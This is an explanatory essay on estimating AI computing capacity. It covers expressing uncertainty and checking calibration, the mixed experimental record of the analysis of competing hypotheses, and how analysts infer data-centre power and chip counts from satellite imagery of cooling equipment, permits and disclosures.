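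Readers can fairly object to a number when the writer doesn't say where it came from. But "likely" expresses the same guess with less information, and the experiments suggest that readers pay attention to how precise a writer is. When Budescu and colleagues showed some volunteers narrower ranges than the IPCC's, those volunteers' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. A public writer can get most of the benefit by putting the number in the sentence, as in "Company X likely (about 70%) had 100,000 H100s at site Y in March 2026."

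### The dispute over confidence levels

Intelligence analysts often label their confidence in a judgment low, moderate or high. Directive 203 requires them to state that confidence in a separate sentence from the likelihood of the event. Instead of "We have high confidence that Company X will likely expand site Y," they have to write "Company X will likely expand site Y. We have high confidence in this judgment because two independent permits describe the expansion."

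A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024 but which covers events only up to April 2019, argues that the agencies have never clearly defined "high confidence" or the other confidence levels. Most agencies agreed that there should be three levels but not on what separates them. They all gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. But most of these factors should also affect the probability. Analysts also seem to choose "moderate" for most reports, so readers learn very little from the label.

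The separate-sentence rule arose because senior officials complained that they couldn't understand the confidence statements. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance to keep likelihood and confidence separate. ODNI added it to the directive in 2015, but agencies were still rewriting their own instructions in December 2018.

The university's paper lays out four options. The agencies could reinforce the levels by defining them properly and testing the new guidance before adopting it. That would work only if the underlying idea is sound, and the paper expresses doubt that it is. They could refine the levels by rebuilding the idea, which came from statistics and may not suit judgments based on a few human sources. They could replace the levels with another way of expressing uncertainty, or they could do nothing. The paper doesn't choose an option and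 asks readers for their views.

Even the paper's example of misuse is debatable. The paper calls it "nonsensical" to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. But in 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that analysts were virtually certain a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons program, and he gave that judgment with low confidence because they couldn't find the rest of the program, such as a plant for extracting bomb material. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat.

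*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), which mentions Hayden's briefing, is the best defense of separate confidence statements. It divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the extent of reasonable disagreement, and how much new information could change the estimate. The third is the most useful because a decision-maker can use it to decide whether to wait.

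The search for Osama bin Laden shows why. In the fall of 2010, officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to find other ways to learn who was inside. By the following spring they had run out of practical methods, and each week of waiting increased the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, still put it at 60%. More evidence was unlikely to settle the matter, and Obama ordered the raid.

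Obama said he found the range of estimates confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that one can always condense such a range into one number. If Obama had trusted those two men equally, he could have used 77.5%. That number is enough for someone who has to act today and wants the best result on average, but they can't learn from it whether a much better estimate will be available next month.

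Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people use this extra information. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three scenarios, including a proposed raid to rescue hostages. Each scenario gave a probability and one sentence on each of the three parts of confidence, which they varied at random. All three parts affected the answers. When the fictional analysts mostly agreed with one another, support for gathering more information averaged 5.19 on a seven-point scale if further study could substantially change their estimate, and 4.31 if it couldn't. When the analysts disagreed, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, because participants wanted to wait in either case.

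In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. The differences between the ratings depended on the question in consistent ways, so they weren't just noise. On Hillary Clinton's chances of winning the 2016 election, people tended to say that they had plenty of evidence and wouldn't change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree, which a single rating of "moderate" would have hidden.

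These experiments support telling readers how easily an estimate could change, but they don't support using a confidence label to do it, because the officials read plain sentences and never saw "low", "moderate" or "high". The experiments also didn't test whether people's confidence was justified, since they didn't check whether the forecasts people called firm changed less later. A publisher that revises its estimates could check this in its own archive. If its "low confidence" estimates change no more than its "high confidence" ones, the label is useless.

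Public writers can say what would change their minds instead of giving a confidence label. The analyst who had only heard a rumor about Brume's data center, for instance, could write: "Brume is probably the tenant (70%). This rests on a rumor, and county records due next month should move the estimate to about 95% or 20%." The current estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Here, the analyst must think 95% is twice as likely as 20%, because two-thirds of 95 plus one-third of 20 is 70. An analyst who expects the records to raise the estimate on average should already be giving a higher one.

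### Checking a publisher's 90% intervals

A claim of 90% certainty means little until someone checks the author's record. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* contrasts political experts, whose confidence readers should discount, with weather forecasters, who judge their own knowledge accurately. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while people who estimate the size of chip fleets may wait years to learn whether they were right, or never find out.

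Without that feedback, people usually make their intervals too narrow. *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982) describes experiments in which students gave ranges that should have missed the true answer at most 2% of the time but missed it about 40% of the time. Showing the students their results helped, but they still missed far too often. A reader who knows nothing else about an author should therefore assume that a 90% interval will contain the truth less than 90% of the time.

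Once enough true values are public, anyone can check an author's accuracy by listing every interval the author published before a chosen date for which a reliable answer has since appeared, then counting how many contain the answer. The list has to use the intervals as first published, because authors often revise them when new information comes out. Each answer must also describe the same thing, on the same date, as the estimate, so a disclosure of the chips a company rents can't be used to test an estimate of the chips it owns.

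Suppose the list has 20 intervals. A well-calibrated author would get about 18 right, but luck matters. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* intervals miss. Adding up the chances for seven or more misses gives the probability that a well-calibrated author would get 13 or fewer right.

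| Intervals that contain the truth | Chance that a well-calibrated author does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 13% |
| 15 of 20 | 4% |
| 14 of 20 | 1% |
| 13 of 20 | 0.2% |

A score of 16 out of 20 is weak evidence against the author's calibration, while 13 is hard to attribute to chance. A good score doesn't prove good calibration, because an author whose "90%" intervals contain the truth only 75% of the time would get 16 or more about 41% of the time. A test with five intervals is even weaker, since a well-calibrated author would get three or fewer right about 8% of the time.

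An author can also pass the check by publishing intervals too wide to be useful. A range of 10,000 to 10 million H100e would contain the true figure for many AI companies. The check should therefore include a measure of interval width, such as the top of each range divided by the bottom.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for estimates of computing power. If one analyst uses the same figure for total chip sales to estimate the fleets of five companies, a mistake in that figure can make all five intervals wrong. Suppose 20 intervals fall into four groups of five, and each group is either all right or all wrong. The chance that a well-calibrated author gets 13 or fewer right then rises from 0.2% to about 5%, because two wrong groups are enough. Epoch AI's intervals for different chip owners share inputs in this way, so a checker should count the separate assumptions the intervals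 test as well as the intervals themselves.

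## Experiments on structured analytic techniques

A structured analytic technique is a step-by-step procedure meant to reduce errors in an analyst's reasoning. US intelligence agencies have promoted these techniques heavily since their failed assessment of Iraq's weapons, and the 2004 law behind their tradecraft standards also calls for them. The techniques are free to copy, so a newsletter writer or a research institute could adopt them right away. But most of the experiments suggest that the best-known technique would not make their estimates more accurate.

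The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes three families of techniques. Diagnostic techniques expose assumptions and weak logic. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list what their conclusion depends on and ask what follows if each item is wrong. Contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, challenge the prevailing view. Imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming and scenarios, help people think of outcomes they would otherwise miss. Supporters expect all of them to make reasoning easier for others to follow and to reduce bias, especially confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest.

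The agencies adopted the techniques without testing them much. When the RAND researchers interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, none of their agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts often told RAND that the techniques take too long, but in Coulthart's survey, analysts under more time pressure were about as likely to use them as the others.

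### How the analysis of competing hypotheses works

Most of the experiments test the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
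3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how well it fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it can't help anyone choose.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. Reject the hypotheses with the most inconsistency and treat the one with the least as the most likely.
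6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the winner.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The controversial step is the fifth, under which a hypothesis with four pieces of strong support and one strong contradiction loses to a hypothesis with almost no evidence either way. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from piling up support for a favored hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. One conflicting fact will rarely refute a specific claim such as "Brume rents this building".

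### When counting inconsistencies picks the wrong answer

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Brume, the invented French lab, or a rival called Cedar uses a certain data center. No other user is plausible, and the analyst initially thinks the two are equally likely. The analyst then learns three facts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if Brume is the user | Chance of finding it if Cedar is the user |
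|---|---|---|
| A permit names Brume's facilities manager as the site contact | 60% | 2% |
| Job ads for the site don't mention Brume | 40% | 80% |
| Brume's published list of its sites leaves this one out | 30% | 90% |

An analyst who marks anything below 50% as inconsistent will count two inconsistencies for Brume and one for Cedar, and will choose Cedar.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, leads to the opposite conclusion. For each hypothesis, the analyst multiplies the starting probability by the chances in that column:

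Brume: 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.036

Cedar: 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.0072

Brume is five times as likely as Cedar to be the user, so the probability that Brume is the user is 83%. The permit is the strongest evidence, because Brume's manager is 30 times as likely to appear on it if Brume is the user as if Cedar is. A simple count gives the permit no more weight than a name missing from a job ad. Rating the permit −2 against Cedar, the lowest rating on the scale, only produces a tie between the two.

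The count also leaves out what the analyst knew beforehand. If Cedar rented nine in ten of this landlord's buildings, the starting probabilities would be 10% for Brume and 90% for Cedar. Brume's final probability would then fall to 36%, but the matrix would stay the same.

Multiplying the chances in Bayes' rule is valid only if the three facts are independent for a given user. If Brume has a secrecy policy that keeps its name out of both the ads and the list, the second omission may add no evidence to the first. Leaving the second omission out of the calculation raises Brume's chance from 83% to 94%.

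### A trial with 50 British analysts

The most detailed test of ACH produced two papers, which together count as one piece of evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami analyzed the participants' probability estimates, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the participants' written notes. The participants were 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

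The analysts all had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They received 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and language, and the share of each tribe that had each trait. If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
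|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. ACH made people more careful in some ways, and its users were much better at judging how useful each fact was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

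Most of the trained analysts didn't follow the method. Only five of the 25 compared the tribes on inconsistent evidence alone, as the course had taught, and 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The trial therefore shows what happens when an organization teaches ACH, not what would happen if analysts applied it faithfully.

Both groups did badly on a problem that came with all the information needed to solve it. Someone who ignored the 12 facts and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by about 10 points on average, less than half the error of either group. ACH has no step for using such starting probabilities, and this result suggests that leaving them out makes estimates much less accurate.

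### Trials with vaguer and overlapping evidence

Real evidence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that used "likely" or "highly likely" and two informants with NATO-style grades such as A1 or F3. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each participant's judgments were consistent with each other and with the probabilities that participant had earlier given for "likely", "A1" and the other terms.

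ACH didn't help on any of the tests. Some cases were identical except that "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, so a consistent person would have given mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers differed from this by 22 points on average and the others' by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they thought was as likely to be false as true still moved their ratings about 30% as much as a claim they thought was certain. The researchers didn't collect such ratings from the other group, which may have had the same fault.

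A related problem, overlapping evidence, matters more for compute estimates. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, tested how people handle it. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, even more so when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Three news stories that repeat one estimate of a company's chips would take up three rows of an ACH matrix, so the method could make circular reporting look like strong evidence. A technique based on Bayes' rule, tested in the same experiment, didn't improve accuracy either.

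Heuer designed ACH to reduce confirmation bias, but the evidence that it does is weak. An early trial by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, 2004) had only 24 participants. ACH reduced the bias among people with no intelligence experience but not among those with some, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. In a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith, cited by Karvetski and Mandel, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

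Heuer's layout for the matrix may also be a poor choice. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in different layouts. Most people who saw Heuer's layout or plain text chose the hypothesis with more support and overlooked the evidence against it, but most of those who saw a matrix with the hypotheses in rows instead of columns did not.

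The same researchers then tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. They found that 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, while 66% weighed evidence on both sides. Confirmation bias may therefore be rarer among analysts than Heuer feared. However, the exercises were short, and the participants had no reputation or favorite theory to protect.

Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers seven articles on six experiments. They conclude that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful, and they advise agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel is also an author of four of the papers described above, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. But Whitesmith worked separately and got a similar result. Dhami and colleagues report that another team also did, in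 a test of 191 law students. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH used the matrix at all.

### The evidence in favor

Coulthart's review of research on 12 techniques was more favorable, finding moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues call the conclusion about ACH unwarranted because the studies behind it were small, often had no proper control group and mostly didn't measure accuracy. Coulthart's findings also count against Heuer's fifth step, since weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. The RAND researchers cite studies in which devil's advocacy left people more confident in their initial view.

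They also describe an experiment from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate, and a companion experiment in which it had little effect. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports better accuracy among people who used a technique for working out which questions to ask. Using structure this way may be more promising than using it to score the answers.

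A more flexible procedure may also work better than a fixed one. The developers of TRACE, a web application for analysts, compared it with unaided reasoning and with a technique that has a set order of steps. People who used TRACE reasoned best. However, the developers were testing their own product, and they graded people's reasoning, which can be good even when the conclusion is wrong.

The RAND researchers read 63 real intelligence reports, 18 of which showed signs of a structured technique. Those 18 considered a wider range of outcomes and were generally better at separating assumptions from judgments. But analysts may choose scenarios when a subject already invites them, and the researchers knew which reports had used a technique when they judged them. They didn't check whether any of the reports turned out to be right. The reports that used techniques were about open-ended futures,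 such as a country's political stability. None used a technique on a factual question with a definite answer, and most questions about chip fleets are of that kind.

### What defenders say

Heuer recommends ACH for controversial issues because it leaves an "audit trail" showing what the analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. That would be valuable even if ACH didn't improve accuracy. The British trial gives some reason to doubt that the matrix is a reliable record, because nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. An auditor who read only the matrix would have misunderstood how they decided. But the researchers could spot the mismatch only because the analysts had filled in a matrix. None of these experiments tested whether a second person finds more mistakes with a matrix than with a well-written paragraph, which is the comparison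 a publisher would need.

Another defense is that laboratory tasks are too unlike real work. Mandel and colleagues reply that real problems are harder and murkier, and that they see no reason why ACH should help there when it fails on easy ones. Their reply isn't entirely convincing, because the tribe problem came with its four hypotheses already listed, so ACH couldn't help anyone think of one they had missed. In real work that could be its main benefit. An analyst who assumes that a new data center belongs to either Brume or Cedar may never consider that a bank has rented it. The graffiti cases addressed the complaint about exact numbers, but their hypotheses were also supplied.

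Some supporters care less about accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that listing warning signs in advance helps people notice weak signals and protects them from hindsight bias, the feeling afterwards that an event was obvious. In the British trial, 18 of the 25 ACH users listed at least one such sign. Of their 68 signs, 22 could have confirmed the conclusion, 19 could have counted against it, and 27 could have done either, depending on the circumstances, which makes those 27 less useful as warnings.

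*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes that analysts combine structured techniques with forecasting methods. The paper does not report a trial, but the combination would have one clear advantage, since forecasts, unlike a matrix, can be scored.

### What made judgments more accurate

The largest gains came from simple arithmetic done after the analysts had finished. In the British trial, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was well over 150%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's numbers to add up correctly, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each number by the total instead cut it to 13. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes another experiment in which this kind of correction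 always improved accuracy.

The correction removes a mistake without adding any knowledge. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, about as much as the analysts were after the correction.

Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points. Averaging just three analysts achieved most of this gain. Some of the gain was mechanical, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which didn't happen with random numbers, so the analysts must have known something that their individual answers obscured. Giving extra weight to analysts whose numbers were more internally consistent did no better than a plain average.

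In a few minutes, a small publisher could have three colleagues each estimate who uses a data center, without seeing one another's answers.

| Colleague | Brume | Cedar | Someone else | Total | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 50% | 25% | 150% | 50%, 33%, 17% |
| Ben | 60% | 45% | 15% | 120% | 50%, 38%, 13% |
| Chloe | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% | 70%, 20%, 10% |

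The average is 57% for Brume, 30% for Cedar and 13% for someone else. The "someone else" column is essential because without it the probabilities for the two names the colleagues thought of would have to add up to 100%. A similar check works for quantities. If a publisher's separate estimates for each owner of a chip add up to more than the manufacturer has sold, at least one of them is too high. The experiments tested probabilities, not chip counts, so it is unknown how much the check improves estimates of chip counts.

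Averaging helps much less when everyone relies on the same source. If three people's estimates of a fleet are each typically off by 30%, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 17%. If all three start from the same sales figure and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still typically off by about 28%. The colleagues should therefore use different evidence where they can, such as power use for one and spending for another.

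Publishers with a long record can also recalibrate, adjusting new probabilities to correct a known bias. The Canadian intelligence forecasts described earlier were too cautious, and moving the numbers closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. Someone whose 70% claims have come true 80% of the time could start writing 80%. An overconfident author needs the opposite correction, so copying the Canadian adjustment without checking one's own record is risky. Few publishers of compute estimates have enough settled claims to check this yet.

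Training in probability looks more useful than training in ACH, at least in the short run. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts a brief lesson in Bayesian reasoning, using diagrams that show percentages as counts of cases. The share of analysts who consistently chose the answer they had just rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% immediately afterwards.

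Prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of a question, are another way to combine judgments. In one study, a classified market for US intelligence analysts produced substantially more accurate forecasts than ordinary analysis did on the same questions. Mandel (2019), who has long urged agencies to try such methods, advises readers to be "somewhat skeptical" both that the market really did better and that pooling many people's views was the reason.

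## Estimating a data center's computing power from satellite images and permits

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a building with tens of thousands of chips has to release that heat outdoors. An analyst can therefore use satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips could use, and from that roughly how many chips there are. Epoch AI publishes such estimates for nearly 100 data centers, along with the formulas behind them.

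### Finding and recognizing a site

The search usually starts with text, not images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases as starting points. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by luck while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio.

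From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows along the walls
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst, adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It also warns that these features vary. The substation may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and a substation next to a data center may serve another building.

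Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of ten meters per pixel. That is enough to date when land was cleared and roofs were finished, but counting fans takes about 30 centimeters per pixel or better. A recent image that sharp costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation's guide, and that price is an obstacle for a newsletter writer.

In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Companies often buy enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power. But some buy much less, and this is becoming more common at the largest AI sites. An estimate based on generators alone would be too low for sites with limited backup. Applications may also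 include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

Permits don't always match what a company builds. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but that photos taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35.

### From cooling units to power

To convert a picture of cooling equipment into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type and from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two formulas do the rest:

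IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity available to servers and other computing equipment. The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1, because the cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

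At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site provides a check because it lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which equals 4,396 watts:

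144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the permit lists the flow of water, and converting that to heat conventionally assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. If it cooled by 12 degrees, the same flow would remove about 254 MW. The match therefore shows that the model's estimate is close to the towers' nominal rating, which may differ from the heat they can remove on a hot day in Omaha.

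Dividing this figure by the overhead gives IT power. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building could support between about 175 and 210 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### From power to chips

If a company has disclosed its chips, an analyst can skip the cooling equipment and work in the other direction:

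IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power includes each chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI considers this method more trustworthy than counting fans, but companies rarely publish the information it requires.

Usually the type of chip is unknown too, so Epoch AI infers it from who owns the building and when the building opened. It assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. A Google site that opened in early 2026 gets a mixture of two generations of TPU, and a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 gets Nvidia's B200. The formula is then:

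Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the two overheads combine to a factor of 1.74. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 2.1, close to the rule of thumb that a data center draws twice the rated power of its chips. The number of chips then converts to H100e in the usual way, by peak 8-bit speed.

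The Lake Mariner site, where Anthropic uses Google's TPUv7, illustrates how to estimate computing power from power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists the site's IT power as 210 MW. Each chip needs about 1.67 kW, including overheads, so the site can power about 126,000 chips. At 2.33 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, the total is about 293,000 H100e.

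An estimate of a site's computing power can depend more on the guess about which chips it uses than on the count of its cooling fans. Huawei's chips deliver much less computing per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of them has only 81,000 H100e. Lake Mariner has almost three times as much computing power per megawatt, so an analyst who got the power exactly right but the chips wrong could be off by almost a factor of three. In November 2026, a new guess about the chips at another Huawei site cut its estimated compute by nearly half, while its estimated power barely changed.

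### Six estimates for one building

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, is unusually well documented. Epoch AI had six sources for its power, some direct reports and some outputs of the cooling and chip models. Their figures for total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as "the most trustworthy and consistent estimate".

Crusoe, the developer, has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a number that appears in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. SpaceX's figures for similar chips at another site imply about 1.91 kilowatts of server power per chip. Using that number for Abilene gives

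50,000 × 1.91 kW × 1.14 = 109 MW of IT power

and, with a peak PUE of 1.4, about 152 MW for the facility. That is close to Epoch AI's choice, and it suggests that 147 is more plausible than 190.

Still, 147 MW was a judgment rather than the result of a formula. The highest of the six values is 29% above it and the lowest only 5% below, so the true figure could be further above the estimate than below it. The six sources are also not all independent. When a power figure and a chip count both come from Crusoe, one mistake or exaggeration by Crusoe would affect both. A writer who cites the 147 MW should also give the range.

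### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI describes its estimates as "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity. In cases where it had a different kind of reference value, such as a power figure calculated from a known number of chips, the model's outputs were between 77% and 118% of that value.

These results probably overstate how accurate the model would be at a new site, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. According to a footnote in the methodology, the largest error was higher before this tuning. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

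The same footnote gives a more useful figure. Estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW has an 80% interval of about 71 to 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval would be about 65 to 154 MW. Epoch AI attributes the 80% figure to "additional analysis", which may have used the same sites again.

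A fair test would compare an estimate from images with a number that the company released later. The best candidate is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. In an image from September 8, 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support 200 MW. When SpaceX filed to sell shares the next year, it reported about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first group of chips there. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as power for the servers alone, which would make the IT power 239 MW.

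| Colossus 2 | Estimate from cooling equipment | IT power implied by SpaceX's figures | Estimate as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW | 84% |
| June 2026 | about 850 MW | 946 MW | 90% |

Both results fall inside the range of 77 to 118%, and both are low. The research firm SemiAnalysis got nearly the same answer from its own count in August 2025. Its *xAI's Colossus 2* lists 119 chillers and roughly 200 MW, so the counting, at least, seems reliable. But this is one site, and the test wasn't blind. Epoch AI last updated its page in August 2026, after the filing, and the figures for June 2026 describe an expansion SpaceX had already announced.

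The Federation's guide reports another comparison, at the first Colossus site. Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. Because the range is so wide, this match is only weak evidence that the method is accurate. The guide's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the guide is not an outside audit.

None of these error figures apply if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers for those of evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. The mistake inflated the estimate because evaporating water removes far more heat per fan than blowing air over a coil. Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. At a smaller site, the same mistake could give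 a believable figure and go unnoticed. The best protection is a second estimate from a permit or a chip count.

Dates have been harder to get right than capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power, including Colossus 2 in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Epoch's later data put Colossus 2 at 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in June. The April figure is well short of 1 GW even after adding 50% for cooling and other overheads, so the site passed the mark two to four months later than forecast. Abilene had 618 MW of IT power in late October and seems to have passed 1 GW of total power around the start of November, about four months late.

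### What analysts can't see from above

Satellite images don't show when a data center changes tenants. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's older site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI noted that an image from June 15 showed "no major changes" since February, apart from some solar panels. When cloud companies rent out their buildings, the deals for particular sites are often secret, and Epoch AI marks some of the owners and users it lists as "speculative".

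The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter. But *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab with another cooling design, which has no central chillers. A model fitted to older equipment will need new data to handle such sites.

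Permits are among the best sources on future buildings, but planned capacity is even less certain because companies can change their plans. Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, as Epoch AI notes in its review of the Stargate sites. Assessments should total planned and working capacity separately.

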